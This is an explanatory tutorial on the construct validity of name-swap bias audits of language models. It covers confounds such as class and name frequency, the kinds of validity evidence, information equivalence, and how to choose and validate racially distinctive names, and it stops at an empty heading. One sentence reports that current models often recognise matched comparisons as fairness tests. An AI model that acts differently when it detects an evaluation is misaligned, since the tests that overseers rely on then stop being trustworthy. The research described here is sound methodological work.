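# Construct validity of prompts in bias evaluations of language models: checking that a prompt measures the intended social attribute

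## What a bias prompt measures, and how it can measure something else

A bias evaluation of a language model tests whether the model treats people differently according to race, gender or another social attribute. Many evaluations change one detail of a prompt, usually a person's name, and compare the answers. This method is easy to run and repeat, but by itself it shows only that the answer changed with the name. Whether the answer changed because of race is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a score as a measure of what the evaluator intended to measure.

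Take a short hiring prompt:

> An employer is filling an administrative post. Emily Walsh has a college degree and five years of office experience. Should the employer invite her to an interview? Answer yes or no.

If the model answers yes for "Emily Walsh" and no for "Lakisha Washington" when every other word in the prompt is the same, race is only one possible reason, because the names differ in other ways that could change the answer. Emily is a much more common name, so it almost certainly appeared more often in the model's training data. The spellings differ, and the model's software may keep one name whole and split the other into pieces. The names also suggest different family backgrounds. In Massachusetts birth records from 1970 to 1986, 96.6 percent of the White girls named Emily had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 55.6 percent of the Black girls named Lakisha.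 Each name also suggests a decade of birth, because names go in and out of fashion, and a reader may take an unfamiliar name for a foreign one.

### What goes in and what comes out

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The hiring prompt doesn't state a race, so any racial information has to come from associations the model learned between the name and other text.

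The evaluator then chooses whether to record a yes or no, a rating, a ranking of several candidates, a passage of free text or the model's probabilities for each answer, and this choice affects what the test can detect. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for Emily and 0.60 for Lakisha. Software that always picks the more likely word prints "yes" both times, so the evaluator sees no difference. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the software would print "yes" for Emily and "no" for Lakisha, even though the gap is much smaller.

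A *name-swap audit* holds a prompt fixed, changes only the person's name and compares the answers, usually over many prompts and many names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one on fourteen models. They built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, gave one profile a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap between the groups, which in percentage points is

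$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n} \times 100$$

where $b$ counts the pairs with a yes for the White name only, $c$ the pairs with a yes for the Black name only, and $n$ all the pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points in favor of White names. In about 94 percent of the pairs the two answers agreed. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine gaps do not survive a correction for testing fourteen models.

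Calling such a gap "bias" assumes a reference point. Bommasani and Liang (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that bias is always a departure from some reference point, and that the evaluator has to state which one. In a name-swap audit, the reference point is equal treatment of the two versions.

### The résumé experiment behind the method

The design comes from labor economics. For the field experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They picked out racially distinctive first names from Massachusetts birth records for 1974 to 1979. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, with 30 respondents per name, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate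 with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because many people do not perceive these names as Black, even though both are distinctively Black in the birth records. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a distinctively Black name to one résumé in each pair.

White names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and Black names 6.45 percent, a difference of 3.20 percentage points, or about 50 percent more callbacks for White names. Because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference, but this doesn't show that race did. They write that, technically, their effects concern the "racial soundingness of names".

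The rival explanation they examined most closely was social class. They used mothers' schooling as a proxy, and their figures give the percentage of babies whose mother had at least finished high school:

| Group | Names used in the experiment | All births in the group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 91.7 | 83.9 |
| Black women | 61.0 | 70.2 |
| White men | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| Black men | 66.7 | 68.9 |

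The gap between White and Black babies was 13.7 points among all girls and 30.7 points among girls with the names in the experiment. For boys, the gaps were 14.6 and 25.0 points. So the class difference between White and Black babies was considerably larger among those with the experiment's names than among all babies.

If employers were reacting to class, names from better-educated families should have drawn more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a negative correlation in all four groups, though none was statistically significant. More common names did not systematically get more callbacks either, and a better home address did not help Black names more than White ones. Class therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole racial gap. But each group had at most nine names, with roughly 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's,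 and a test that small could easily miss a moderate class effect.

Researchers have since applied the design to language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the design from the résumé studies to audits of hiring emails, salary recommendations and general advice. An employer who got the same résumé under two names would notice, so the economists had to send different résumés and compare averages. Testing a model avoids this problem because it can judge the identical text under both names in separate requests.

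Other things are harder with a model than in the field experiment. The Chicago survey is evidence of what people took the names to signal, but a model may infer something different. Gao and colleagues drew on the 2004 names, and the main text of their paper reports no test of whether the fourteen models associate them with race. The field experiment also sampled many employers, while 24,024 answers from one model reflect only that model and one prompt wording. Employers did not know that they were in an experiment, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that five current models very often label openly matched comparisons as fairness tests. Finally, a callback was an employer's actual decision, whereas a model's one-word answer to a test prompt is only a proxy for what the model would do inside a hiring product.

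### Construct, cue and confound

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a *construct* as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is one example. In a name-swap audit, the construct is the model's response to perceived race, which nobody can observe directly. The *cue* is the part of the prompt meant to signal the social attribute. Researchers can easily confuse the cue with the construct and write "Black applicants" when they mean "profiles with these forty names". To avoid this, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for name signals, not as anyone's actual demographics.

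How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on what they claim a result shows. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. An investigator can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting this correlation. If they claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they also have to consider whether it might instead measure academic ambition. To decide, they look for results that would be expected under one explanation but not the other. For instance, if the scores are unrelated to vocational aims and social class, ambition is an unlikely explanation.

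The same goes for names. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes 2.12 points more often for one list of names than for another. That result is complete as a description of what happened, and an applicant with one of those names has reason to care about it whatever the cause. The claim that the model discriminates by race is about a construct, so supporting it requires showing that race explains the difference better than the alternatives do.

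Those rivals are *confounds*, properties that vary with the cue and could produce the measured difference by themselves. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a confound that did harm in American healthcare. Models meant to find the patients with the greatest care needs used the cost of care as a measure of need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than White patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

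For a name-swap audit the problem can be written as a sum, if one assumes for simplicity that the effects add up:

$$\text{gap} = \text{race} + \text{class} + \text{frequency} + \text{other properties} + \text{random error}$$

The evaluator observes only the left side. A gap of 3 points in favor of White names could come entirely from race, or 1 point could come from race and 2 from class. It could also combine a 1-point preference for Black applicants with a 4-point penalty for names that suggest poverty. More data of the same kind will reduce the random error but won't separate the other terms.

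A gap of zero is no easier to interpret, because opposing effects can cancel out, or the model may never have connected the names with race. Vohra and Ravikiran ran 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the class associations that names carry. They also acknowledge that the differences could have shrunk if the names conveyed race only weakly, but they did not measure how well the names conveyed it.

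### Kinds of validity evidence

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, four of which matter most for choosing names. The seven include content and predictive validity, which Cronbach and Meehl had treated as separate from construct validity.

*Content validity* means that a test captures all the relevant parts of the construct and leaves out irrelevant ones. The Black women's names in the 2004 experiment accounted for 7.1 percent of births in their group, and the Black men's names for 3.1 percent. A model's response to Lakisha and Jamal may therefore poorly predict how it treats the many Black applicants with names like Michael, whose race it might infer from a college or club on the résumé.

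*Convergent validity* requires agreement with other measures of the same construct. An evaluator could replace the name Lakisha with a statement that the applicant is a Black woman, then check whether the model's answers shift in the same way. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.84 between shifts from names and shifts from stated identities, but only about 0.49 between shifts from African American dialect and those from other cues.

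A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not pick up attributes it isn't meant to measure. Kenya and Latonya were both distinctively Black names in the Massachusetts records, but 70.2 percent of the Kenyas had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 31.3 percent of the Latonyas. If a model's scores differ as much between Kenya and Latonya as between Emily and Lakisha, the prompt is probably measuring class or some other difference between the first two names.

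*Predictive validity* means that the measurements predict related outcomes outside the test. If a yes-or-no audit shows that one model favors White names more strongly than another does, it should also favor them more strongly when both models shortlist candidates from full résumés.

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) adds *ecological validity* to the scheme. This is the extent to which results carry over to the world outside the experiment. A prompt that shows one short profile and allows a one-word reply is quite different from a recruiter's system that compares hundreds of applications and writes a paragraph on each.

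Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree, and an audit can have strong evidence for one aspect of it and none for another.

Often nobody has gathered evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 percent defined the phenomenon they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Some evidence of construct validity was given for 53.4 percent, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or coding, so the percentages should not be taken as rates for bias audits, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues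 found similar gaps in a survey of 90 bias tests.

### Why a repeatable answer is not enough

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. It is easy to demonstrate, which may be why it is so often used in place of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic errors.

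Jacobs and Wallach use the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each reading equals the true height plus a random error, and the average of many readings approaches the true height if the ruler is accurate. If the ruler is missing its first two centimeters, the readings can agree perfectly but will all be two centimeters too high.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, so a repeated prompt should get the same answer, though some services still vary a little. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore mostly due to this setting. Their large sample gives the 2.12-point gap a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43, but this covers only sampling error. If the model simply gave rare names lower scores, the gap would reappear in every run and with any new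 list on which the Black names were rarer.

Unreliable scores are still a problem, since a gap that appears inconsistently cannot support any interpretation. But Cronbach and Meehl warned against listing consistency figures as evidence of validity, and noted that high internal consistency can even lower validity.

Tonneau and colleagues took first names from three sources with very little overlap and measured, for each prompt, how much adding a name changed the model's answer. The pattern of changes correlated at about 0.99 between sources, which is excellent reliability. But the changes for Black names and for White names also correlated with each other at about 0.99, so much of what the test consistently measured was the effect of adding any name at all. Because correlation ignores constant differences between groups, the researchers also compared average outcomes. For names, they found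 little or no difference between Black and White.

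## Stating the attribute and the comparison before writing prompts

Before choosing names, an evaluator has to decide which attribute the audit concerns, who perceives it, and what harm could follow. The evaluator also has to decide how a good model would behave and which comparison would reveal a model that behaves otherwise.

Writing down "race" doesn't fully specify the attribute, because a recruiter, a survey respondent and a model might each infer a different race from the same name, and the applicant might identify with none of them. In a name-swap audit, the relevant inference is the model's, even if the evidence that the names signal race comes from surveys of people.

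The harm being studied determines which output to record. An evaluator concerned that qualified applicants will lose interviews needs the model's interview decisions, while one concerned about demeaning language in candidate summaries needs the text of the summaries. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, recommend fixing the scope and the research question before picking a test, partly because researchers tend to describe narrow tests too broadly. A test of whether a model links women with nursing measures an association between gender and occupation, not gender bias in general, and that association may not affect the model's decisions.

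### What earlier bias tests left unstated

Many published tests skipped some of these decisions. For a survey released in May 2023, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues started with 406 papers and kept the 77 that proposed bias tests using prompts or templates, which contained 90 tests in total. For each test, they recorded what its designers meant by bias and what they wanted a model to do. To look for mismatches between the idea and its execution, they separately recorded how the designers carried out the test, including the task, the source of the prompts, the metric and the words that stood for each group.

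In 11 percent of the tests, the reviewers could not tell which bias the researchers were studying, and in 22 percent they could not tell what a good outcome would have been. They found no reasons for the choice of demographic terms in 71 percent, and in 20 percent the researchers had not listed the terms. The reviewers divided up the papers, so most had only one coder, and they acknowledge that judging clarity is subjective. The figures describe the field in early 2023, so they shouldn't be read as rates for current audits.

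One of the prompts they discuss comes from a 2021 test of ethnic bias by Ahn and Oh: "People who came from ... are pirates". The model fills the gap with a country, and Ahn and Oh count it as biased to the extent that it favors particular countries, such as Somalia over Austria. But it isn't obvious what the model should do instead. Suppose it gives Somalia a probability of 6 percent and Austria 1 percent. With a neutral word in place of "pirates" it gives each country 1 percent, and with "seamen" it again gives 6 percent and 1 percent. Whether this model is biased depends on the standard:

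| What an unbiased model would do | Verdict on this model |
|---|---|
| Give every country the same probability | Biased |
| Give countries the same probabilities as with a neutral word | Biased |
| Keep the same gap between the two countries for all sea-related words, flattering or not | Not biased |
| Give the same probability to countries with similar geography | No verdict, because Austria has no coast |

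A model can meet either of the top two standards only by ignoring that Austria is landlocked. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that the researcher has to choose a standard and connect it to a harm, but they don't say which standard is best. Someone worried about hostility toward Somalis would have good reason to compare "pirates" with "seamen", since geography affects both words and hostility should mainly affect "pirates".

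Hiring looks easier, because most people would agree that if the résumé contains all the legitimate evidence, the answer shouldn't change with the name. But equal treatment isn't enough for good behavior, because a model that rejects every applicant would also treat them equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues make a similar point about text generation, where a model could write equally negative things about every group. They also note that people can reasonably want different things from a model. One evaluator might want its associations between gender and occupation to match employment statistics without exaggerating them, while another might want no association.

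### Three quantities a name swap might estimate

Even after an evaluator has settled on equal treatment, a name swap could estimate the effect of the name itself, the effect of perceived race with class held equal, or the effect of race together with what it usually implies. Each of these requires different names in the prompts.

Take the name Kenya again. Its figure for mothers' schooling in the Massachusetts birth records, 70.2 percent, happens to equal the average for all Black girls. Now imagine a model with two simple tendencies. It says yes 1 point less often for a Black name than for a White name of the same class, and 0.1 points less often for each percentage point by which mothers' schooling falls. (These effects are invented, and the example ignores name frequency and spelling.) The gap then depends on which White name the evaluator pairs with Kenya:

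| Quantity | White name to pair with Kenya | Mothers who finished high school | Gap in favor of the White name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the names themselves | Emily | 96.6% | 3.6 points |
| Perceived race, class held equal | One that matches Kenya on schooling | 70.2% | 1.0 point |
| Race with the class it usually implies | One that matches the average for White girls | 83.9% | 2.4 points |

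All three gaps are correct for the same model. The Emily comparison measures how an applicant named Kenya would fare against an applicant named Emily. But an evaluator who reports 3.6 points as the effect of race has included a class difference almost twice as large as the one between the average White girl and the average Black girl.

A White name at 70.2 percent is well below the White average, so the 1.0-point result, which holds class equal, describes an unusual set of White names. The evaluator could instead match at 83.9 percent and use unusual Black names. Both matches would give the same result in this invented model, but they will give different results if a real model's response to race varies with class, so the evaluator should report which one they used. Birth records are also only a proxy for what a name suggests, which is why researchers have surveyed people about the class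 they perceive in names.

### Information equivalence

Researchers can hold class equal by matching the names, or by keeping the names unchanged and stating the applicant's background in the prompt. Political scientists have studied how well the second method works on people.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined studies that change one detail of an imaginary scenario and compare people's reactions. Such a study can isolate the effect of that detail only if the change leaves respondents' beliefs about everything else in the background as they were. They call this condition *information equivalence*:

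$$B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

$Z$ is the version of the text, and $B_i$ is what respondent $i$ believes about the background. Even when the versions are randomly assigned, the text may affect responses through a belief the researcher didn't mean to change.

In Dafoe and colleagues' main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons and were asked whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also ran *placebo tests*, which asked about background features that should have been the same whether or not the country was a democracy, such as its region, religion and wealth ten years earlier. In the basic version of the scenario, answers about all ten features differed between the two groups. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a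 rich, mostly White and Christian country allied with the United States. That is a sensible inference from the real world, but it means that the experiment did not vary democracy alone.

They then tested ways to prevent this. Telling people to consider the situation in general terms barely helped. Adding details about trade and alliances reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but left large differences on religion, region and oil. The best results came from a story in which chance decided whether a country stayed a democracy. An assassin's bullet either killed the president and the army took over, or only wounded him and democracy survived.

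In Dafoe and colleagues' fourth experiment, respondents judged a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. One version included an assessment of the applicant as a poor or excellent worker, so that respondents would not guess at her work ethic. This narrowed the differences by name in beliefs about her work experience and criminal convictions. But respondents still differed by name on whether she had grown up poor and whether she was likely to have another child within two years. The researchers therefore caution against treating the remaining effect as proof of racial animus. They could not use a chance event here, because it is hard to imagine one that determines a person's race without changing the rest of their background.

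For a language model, the corresponding condition is that the name changes what the model infers about race and nothing else that bears on the decision. An evaluator can check this by asking the model about the applicant's background in separate prompts. Testing a model avoids one difficulty of field experiments, because the model receives the whole prompt. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* discusses emails that state the sender's political party so that legislators won't infer it from race. But legislators see the party only if they open the email, and the name may already have influenced who opens it.

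Extra details can also worsen confounding. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of placing the imaginary country in the Middle East. The link between democracy and religion is stronger there than elsewhere, so specifying the region would widen the difference in beliefs about religion. A prompt that specifies too much may also describe a very rare kind of person.

### Whether race can be separated from its correlates

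Information equivalence requires a list of background features that should stay the same. For race, scholars disagree about what belongs on that list.

The disagreement starts from a common view that a cause is something an experimenter could change while holding other things fixed. Nobody can change a person's race this way. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceived race instead. In a hiring experiment, the subject is then the employer, and the treatment is the employer's perception of the applicant's race. The applicant's schooling and work history can be identical in both versions of the application.

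Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should break race down into elements, such as name, neighborhood, dialect and skin color. A researcher can expose people to a cue for race, or can study how an element that varies within a racial group affects outcomes. The causal claim is then about something that varied. There is also evidence that the elements differ in how well they explain outcomes. In a lecture on the same idea, Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite a finding that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, but less in Guatemala. They present the approach as a partial solution.

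Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that trying to change only an applicant's race misunderstands what race is. On this account, race is a system of social meanings built up through slavery, segregation and immigration law, and those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about an applicant. Suppose a Black and a White applicant both list a high school diploma. Because segregation and neglect left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, an employer may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could say that both applicants attended the same mostly White school, but employers may then make new assumptions about how the Black applicant got there. Choosing an integrated school can also affect how employers see the applicants, because such schools are rare in many cities. Even résumés that match word for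 word may therefore not present candidates who differ only in race.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that the bundle metaphor fails for a related reason. It implies that each stick keeps its effect when removed, but its effect may depend on how the parts fit together.

Kohler-Hausmann still considers audits valuable. When employers respond differently to the two résumés, most people recognize discrimination because they already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same response. That belief is a moral judgment and cannot come from the experiment. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, people will disagree about whether this is sex discrimination, even though the researcher matched the clothes.

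Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep the claim that race can cause a decision while accepting that race is socially constructed. They compare race to the color red. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, we can correctly say it pecked because the object was red, even though the object was also a specific shade, such as crimson or scarlet. In the same way, race can cause a decision through the more specific features that make it up, provided the researcher states which features those are. The comparison also suggests checking whether the model responds in much the same way to Kenya, Latonya and Lakisha. If it doesn't, "Black name" is a poor summary of the cause, as "red" would be if the bird treated the shades differently.

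The main question for an evaluator is whether class is a confound or part of what they want to measure. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which Black names led people to form beliefs about class and criminal records. If the construct is everything that perceiving race involves, matching on class removes part of the effect. If the construct is discrimination, matching may be justified, but the researcher has to explain why applicants of equal class are the fair comparison. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to researchers who make this choice without saying so and present it as a technical matter.

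A hiring audit can go ahead without resolving the philosophical question. An employer has no good reason to act on a guess about an applicant's childhood, and a penalty based on such a guess still means fewer interviews for Black applicants. The effect of race together with its usual implications is therefore the better measure of harm, and the comparison at equal class helps explain where the harm comes from. Both comparisons are easy to run on a model, and a difference between their results suggests that assumptions about class affect how the model treats applicants.

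### Names as labels for people

Everything so far assumes that sorting names by race is acceptable. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) raises scientific and ethical objections to using names as demographic labels.

The scientific objection is that names are poor evidence of who people are. Lockhart and colleagues compared the output of name-based tools with what nearly 20,000 social science authors reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent depending on the tool. The tools misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. Dropping ambiguous names doesn't fix this, because it changes who is in the sample. Associations with names also differ between countries. For example,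 parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany.

The ethical objection is that these mistakes mostly harm people whom other systems already misclassify. A tool that infers gender from names will misgender many transgender people and usually has no category for non-binary people. Sorting names into separate groups can also reinforce the idea that social groups have clear boundaries.

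Gautam and colleagues accept studies of what a model associates with a name, such as studies showing that it links the name Marius with being male. They consider it unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people from names alone, for example by using a list of authors' names to count the women in a field. They call using invented people to learn about bias "marginally acceptable", because it violates nobody's autonomy but still entrenches folk theories about names and identity.

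A name-swap audit with fictional applicants belongs in this last category. It can support claims about how a model treats names that a specified group of people reads as Black or White. It can't measure how often the model harms actual Black applicants, many of whom have names that don't signal their race, and it doesn't justify inferring real applicants' race from their names. Identity differs from perception, so a name can be weak evidence of how someone identifies and still strongly affect how an employer or a model responds to them.

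### A completed claim statement

Before drafting more prompts, the evaluator might write down the attribute and the comparison for the administrative post in the hiring prompt, including a one-point margin. The margin is a judgment about the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and another evaluator could defend a different one.

> We are testing whether this model responds differently to names that suggest a Black woman and names that suggest a White woman when it decides whether an employer should interview an applicant for an administrative post. The perceiver is the model. We will use names that US adults reliably read as intended and check separately what the model infers from them. The harm is that a qualified applicant loses an interview. A good model gives the same answer to both versions of a profile and answers yes for applicants who meet the stated requirements. Our main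 comparison uses names that match the average class background of each group, so it estimates the effect of race together with the class it usually implies. A second comparison uses names matched on class. In each comparison, we will count a difference of more than 1 percentage point in the rate of yes answers, in either direction, as unequal treatment. Our conclusions will cover this model, these prompts and these names. We will not describe the results as the model's treatment of Black applicants in general, and we will not use names to infer any real person's race.

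## Choosing names that people read as intended

To build the lists of names for the two comparisons in the claim statement, the evaluator draws candidate names from population records, finds out how people perceive them, discards the ones people misread, and matches the rest on other perceived traits.

Researchers have often chosen names without surveying how people perceive them. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race in letters, applications or emails. Only 17.5 percent had tested perceptions of the names. Another 37.5 percent reused Bertrand and Mullainathan's names or a list from a popular book, and 10 percent gave no details.

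### Drawing candidates from population records

Several public records and datasets link names to race. New York State's birth records give the mother's race and education for each name. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (2022) uses voter files from six Southern states with 37.8 million registered voters, most of whom reported their own race. Konstantinos Tzioumis built a list of first names from mortgage applications, and the US Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of common surnames. Each source leaves people out. For example, mortgage records omit most renters, and birth records cover newborns, who are two decades away from applying for office jobs.

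Researchers usually select names by the share of people with the name who belong to the group. That share depends on the size of the group as well as on naming habits. Imagine a name that 8 in every 1,000 Black voters and 1 in every 1,000 White voters have. In Louisiana, 31.3 percent of registered voters are Black and 63.0 percent are White, so among Black and White voters with this name, the Black share is

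$$\frac{8 \times 31.3}{8 \times 31.3 + 1 \times 63.0} = 0.80$$

In Florida, where the figures are 13.7 and 60.6 percent, the same calculation gives 0.64. An evaluator who requires 75 percent would accept the name in one state and reject it in the other, even though naming habits are the same in both. A cutoff therefore means little unless the evaluator also states which population they used.

Kim and Crabtree provide software for searching a dataset of 600 full names, which they and four colleagues published in 2023. For White, Asian and Hispanic first names, the researchers required at least 90 percent of people with the name to belong to the group. They lowered the threshold to 80 percent for Black first names because few are that distinctively Black. Their surname thresholds were 90 percent for White and Asian names, 80 percent for Hispanic names and 45 percent for Black names. They combined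 each group's ten most common first names with its ten most common surnames, which gave 400 full names, and added 200 that pair an English first name with an Asian surname.

Names that pass such thresholds are uncommon. Gaddis reports that in New York from 1994 to 2012, only 18.9 percent of Black children had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Mothers who are not Black also give their children these names. About 80 percent of the Jamals had Black mothers, but only 56 percent of the Keishas did, and researchers have used both names to signal Black applicants.

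### Finding out how people read the names

A name can be distinctively Black in birth records without people recognizing it as Black. To survey people's perceptions, Gaddis chose 80 Black, 80 White and 40 Hispanic first names, using the New York birth records and earlier audits. Between September 2014 and August 2015, 7,881 people completed the survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw 20 names and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one, or "none". Gaddis randomly varied which names people saw and whether the names came with surnames. Letting people type their own answer was a good choice, because offering only "Black" and "White" would have forced people with no association to guess.

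Recognition depended heavily on the education of the mothers who chose the name:

| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of names | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The quarters are separate for each race. The White figures include names that Gaddis paired with Black or Hispanic surnames, which lowered recognition.)

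DaShawn and Tanisha are more common among children of less educated Black mothers, and more than 95 percent of respondents read the names as Black when they came with a Black surname. Jalen and Nia are more common among children of better educated Black mothers, and respondents were less likely to read those names as Black.

The racial makeup of the names explains little of the difference in recognition by mothers' education. Educated Black mothers might choose names that White mothers also use, so Gaddis ran a regression that held constant the share of mothers who were Black. Compared with the middle half, the odds that people read a name as Black were still 2.84 times as high for the lowest quarter and 0.43 times as high for the highest. The middle half's recognition rate of 76.8 percent means odds of 0.768 / 0.232, or 3.31. Multiplying these odds by the two ratios and converting back gives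 rates of about 90 and 59 percent, almost the same as in the table.

### Discarding names that people misread

Researchers often set a minimum recognition rate for names. Before an experiment on scarce medical resources, *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas* had 100 Americans judge the race and gender of 31 names. It used 24 of them, each judged correctly by at least 80 percent of the participants.

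This step catches names that look suitable in population records but that people don't read as intended. Bria was a popular Black name in the New York records, but fewer than 65 percent of Gaddis's respondents read it as Black, even with a Black surname. In Wolf (2017), *Study suggests researchers look more closely at connections between names and race*, Gaddis warns that an audit comparing Bria with Alison might find no discrimination because Bria is too weak a signal of race. Of the 80 Black names, 20 had recognition rates below 75 percent with a Black surname, and 30 had rates above 90 percent.

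A recognition rate is itself an estimate. With $n$ raters and a rate of $p$, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 raters and 14 points with the 30 raters per name in Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey. In the 600-name dataset, Lakisha Jackson had the highest recognition rate of any Black name, at 89.1 percent, with a confidence interval from about 80 to 98 percent. The top White name was Thomas Wagner, at 93.1 percent. Picking the highest-scoring names also favors those whose raters happened to agree, so the final list is worth testing on a new sample.

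The choice of raters matters too. In the same dataset, people identified names from their own group 85 percent of the time and names from other groups 71 percent of the time.

Discarding misread names makes the class problem worse. The names that people recognize best as Black come disproportionately from less educated mothers, so a strict cutoff removes many of the names that could have balanced the list by class. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 percent may make the racial signal clearer but also widen the class difference.

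### How a weak cue can produce a null result

Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2016), in *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants*, tried to avoid this trade-off by using names without a strong class connotation. The Black applicants had the first names Chloe and Ryan and the surnames Washington and Jefferson. They sent nearly 9,000 fictitious résumés to employers in seven US cities and found little evidence that employers preferred any race or gender. News reports treated the result as a sign of racial progress, even though only the surnames signaled race.

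A simple formula shows what a weak signal does to the result. Let $p$ be the share of employers who read the Black-coded name as Black, $q$ the share who read the White-coded name as Black, and $d$ the difference in callbacks between applicants whom employers perceive as White and those they perceive as Black. If employers treat everyone else as White, then

$$\text{expected gap} = (p - q) \times d$$

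Suppose $d$ is 3.2 points, the callback gap in the 2004 experiment, and nobody misreads the White names. If 90 percent of employers recognize the Black names, the expected gap is 2.9 points. In Gaddis's survey, people read White first names with Black surnames as White 67.9 percent of the time, so at most 32 percent could have read them as Black. At 32 percent, the expected gap is 1.0 point, and detecting it with the same confidence would take about eight times as many résumés as detecting the 2.9-point gap.

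The cue may have been stronger than this, because Gaddis's figure averages over six surnames, and Washington and Jefferson are the two most distinctively Black of them. Employers may also read names differently from survey respondents. But Darolia and colleagues can't rule out the weak-cue explanation without having measured recognition.

There is a reasonable case for signaling race through surnames. They avoid the class associations of a first name like Lakisha, and census data show that about 90 percent of people named Washington and 75 percent of people named Jefferson are Black. Gaddis told Wolf that the motive made sense but that the names could not support a strong conclusion about discrimination. The applicants were also realistic, since most Black Americans don't have distinctively Black first names. The experiment is therefore fair evidence of how employers respond to an application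 from a Chloe Washington, but much weaker evidence of how they treat an applicant they believe is Black.

Gaddis compares the experiment with two other audits from the same period, which covered similar questions in many of the same cities but used different names and reached different findings on race. The names are a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference, because the audits also differed in other ways.

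### What else the names suggest

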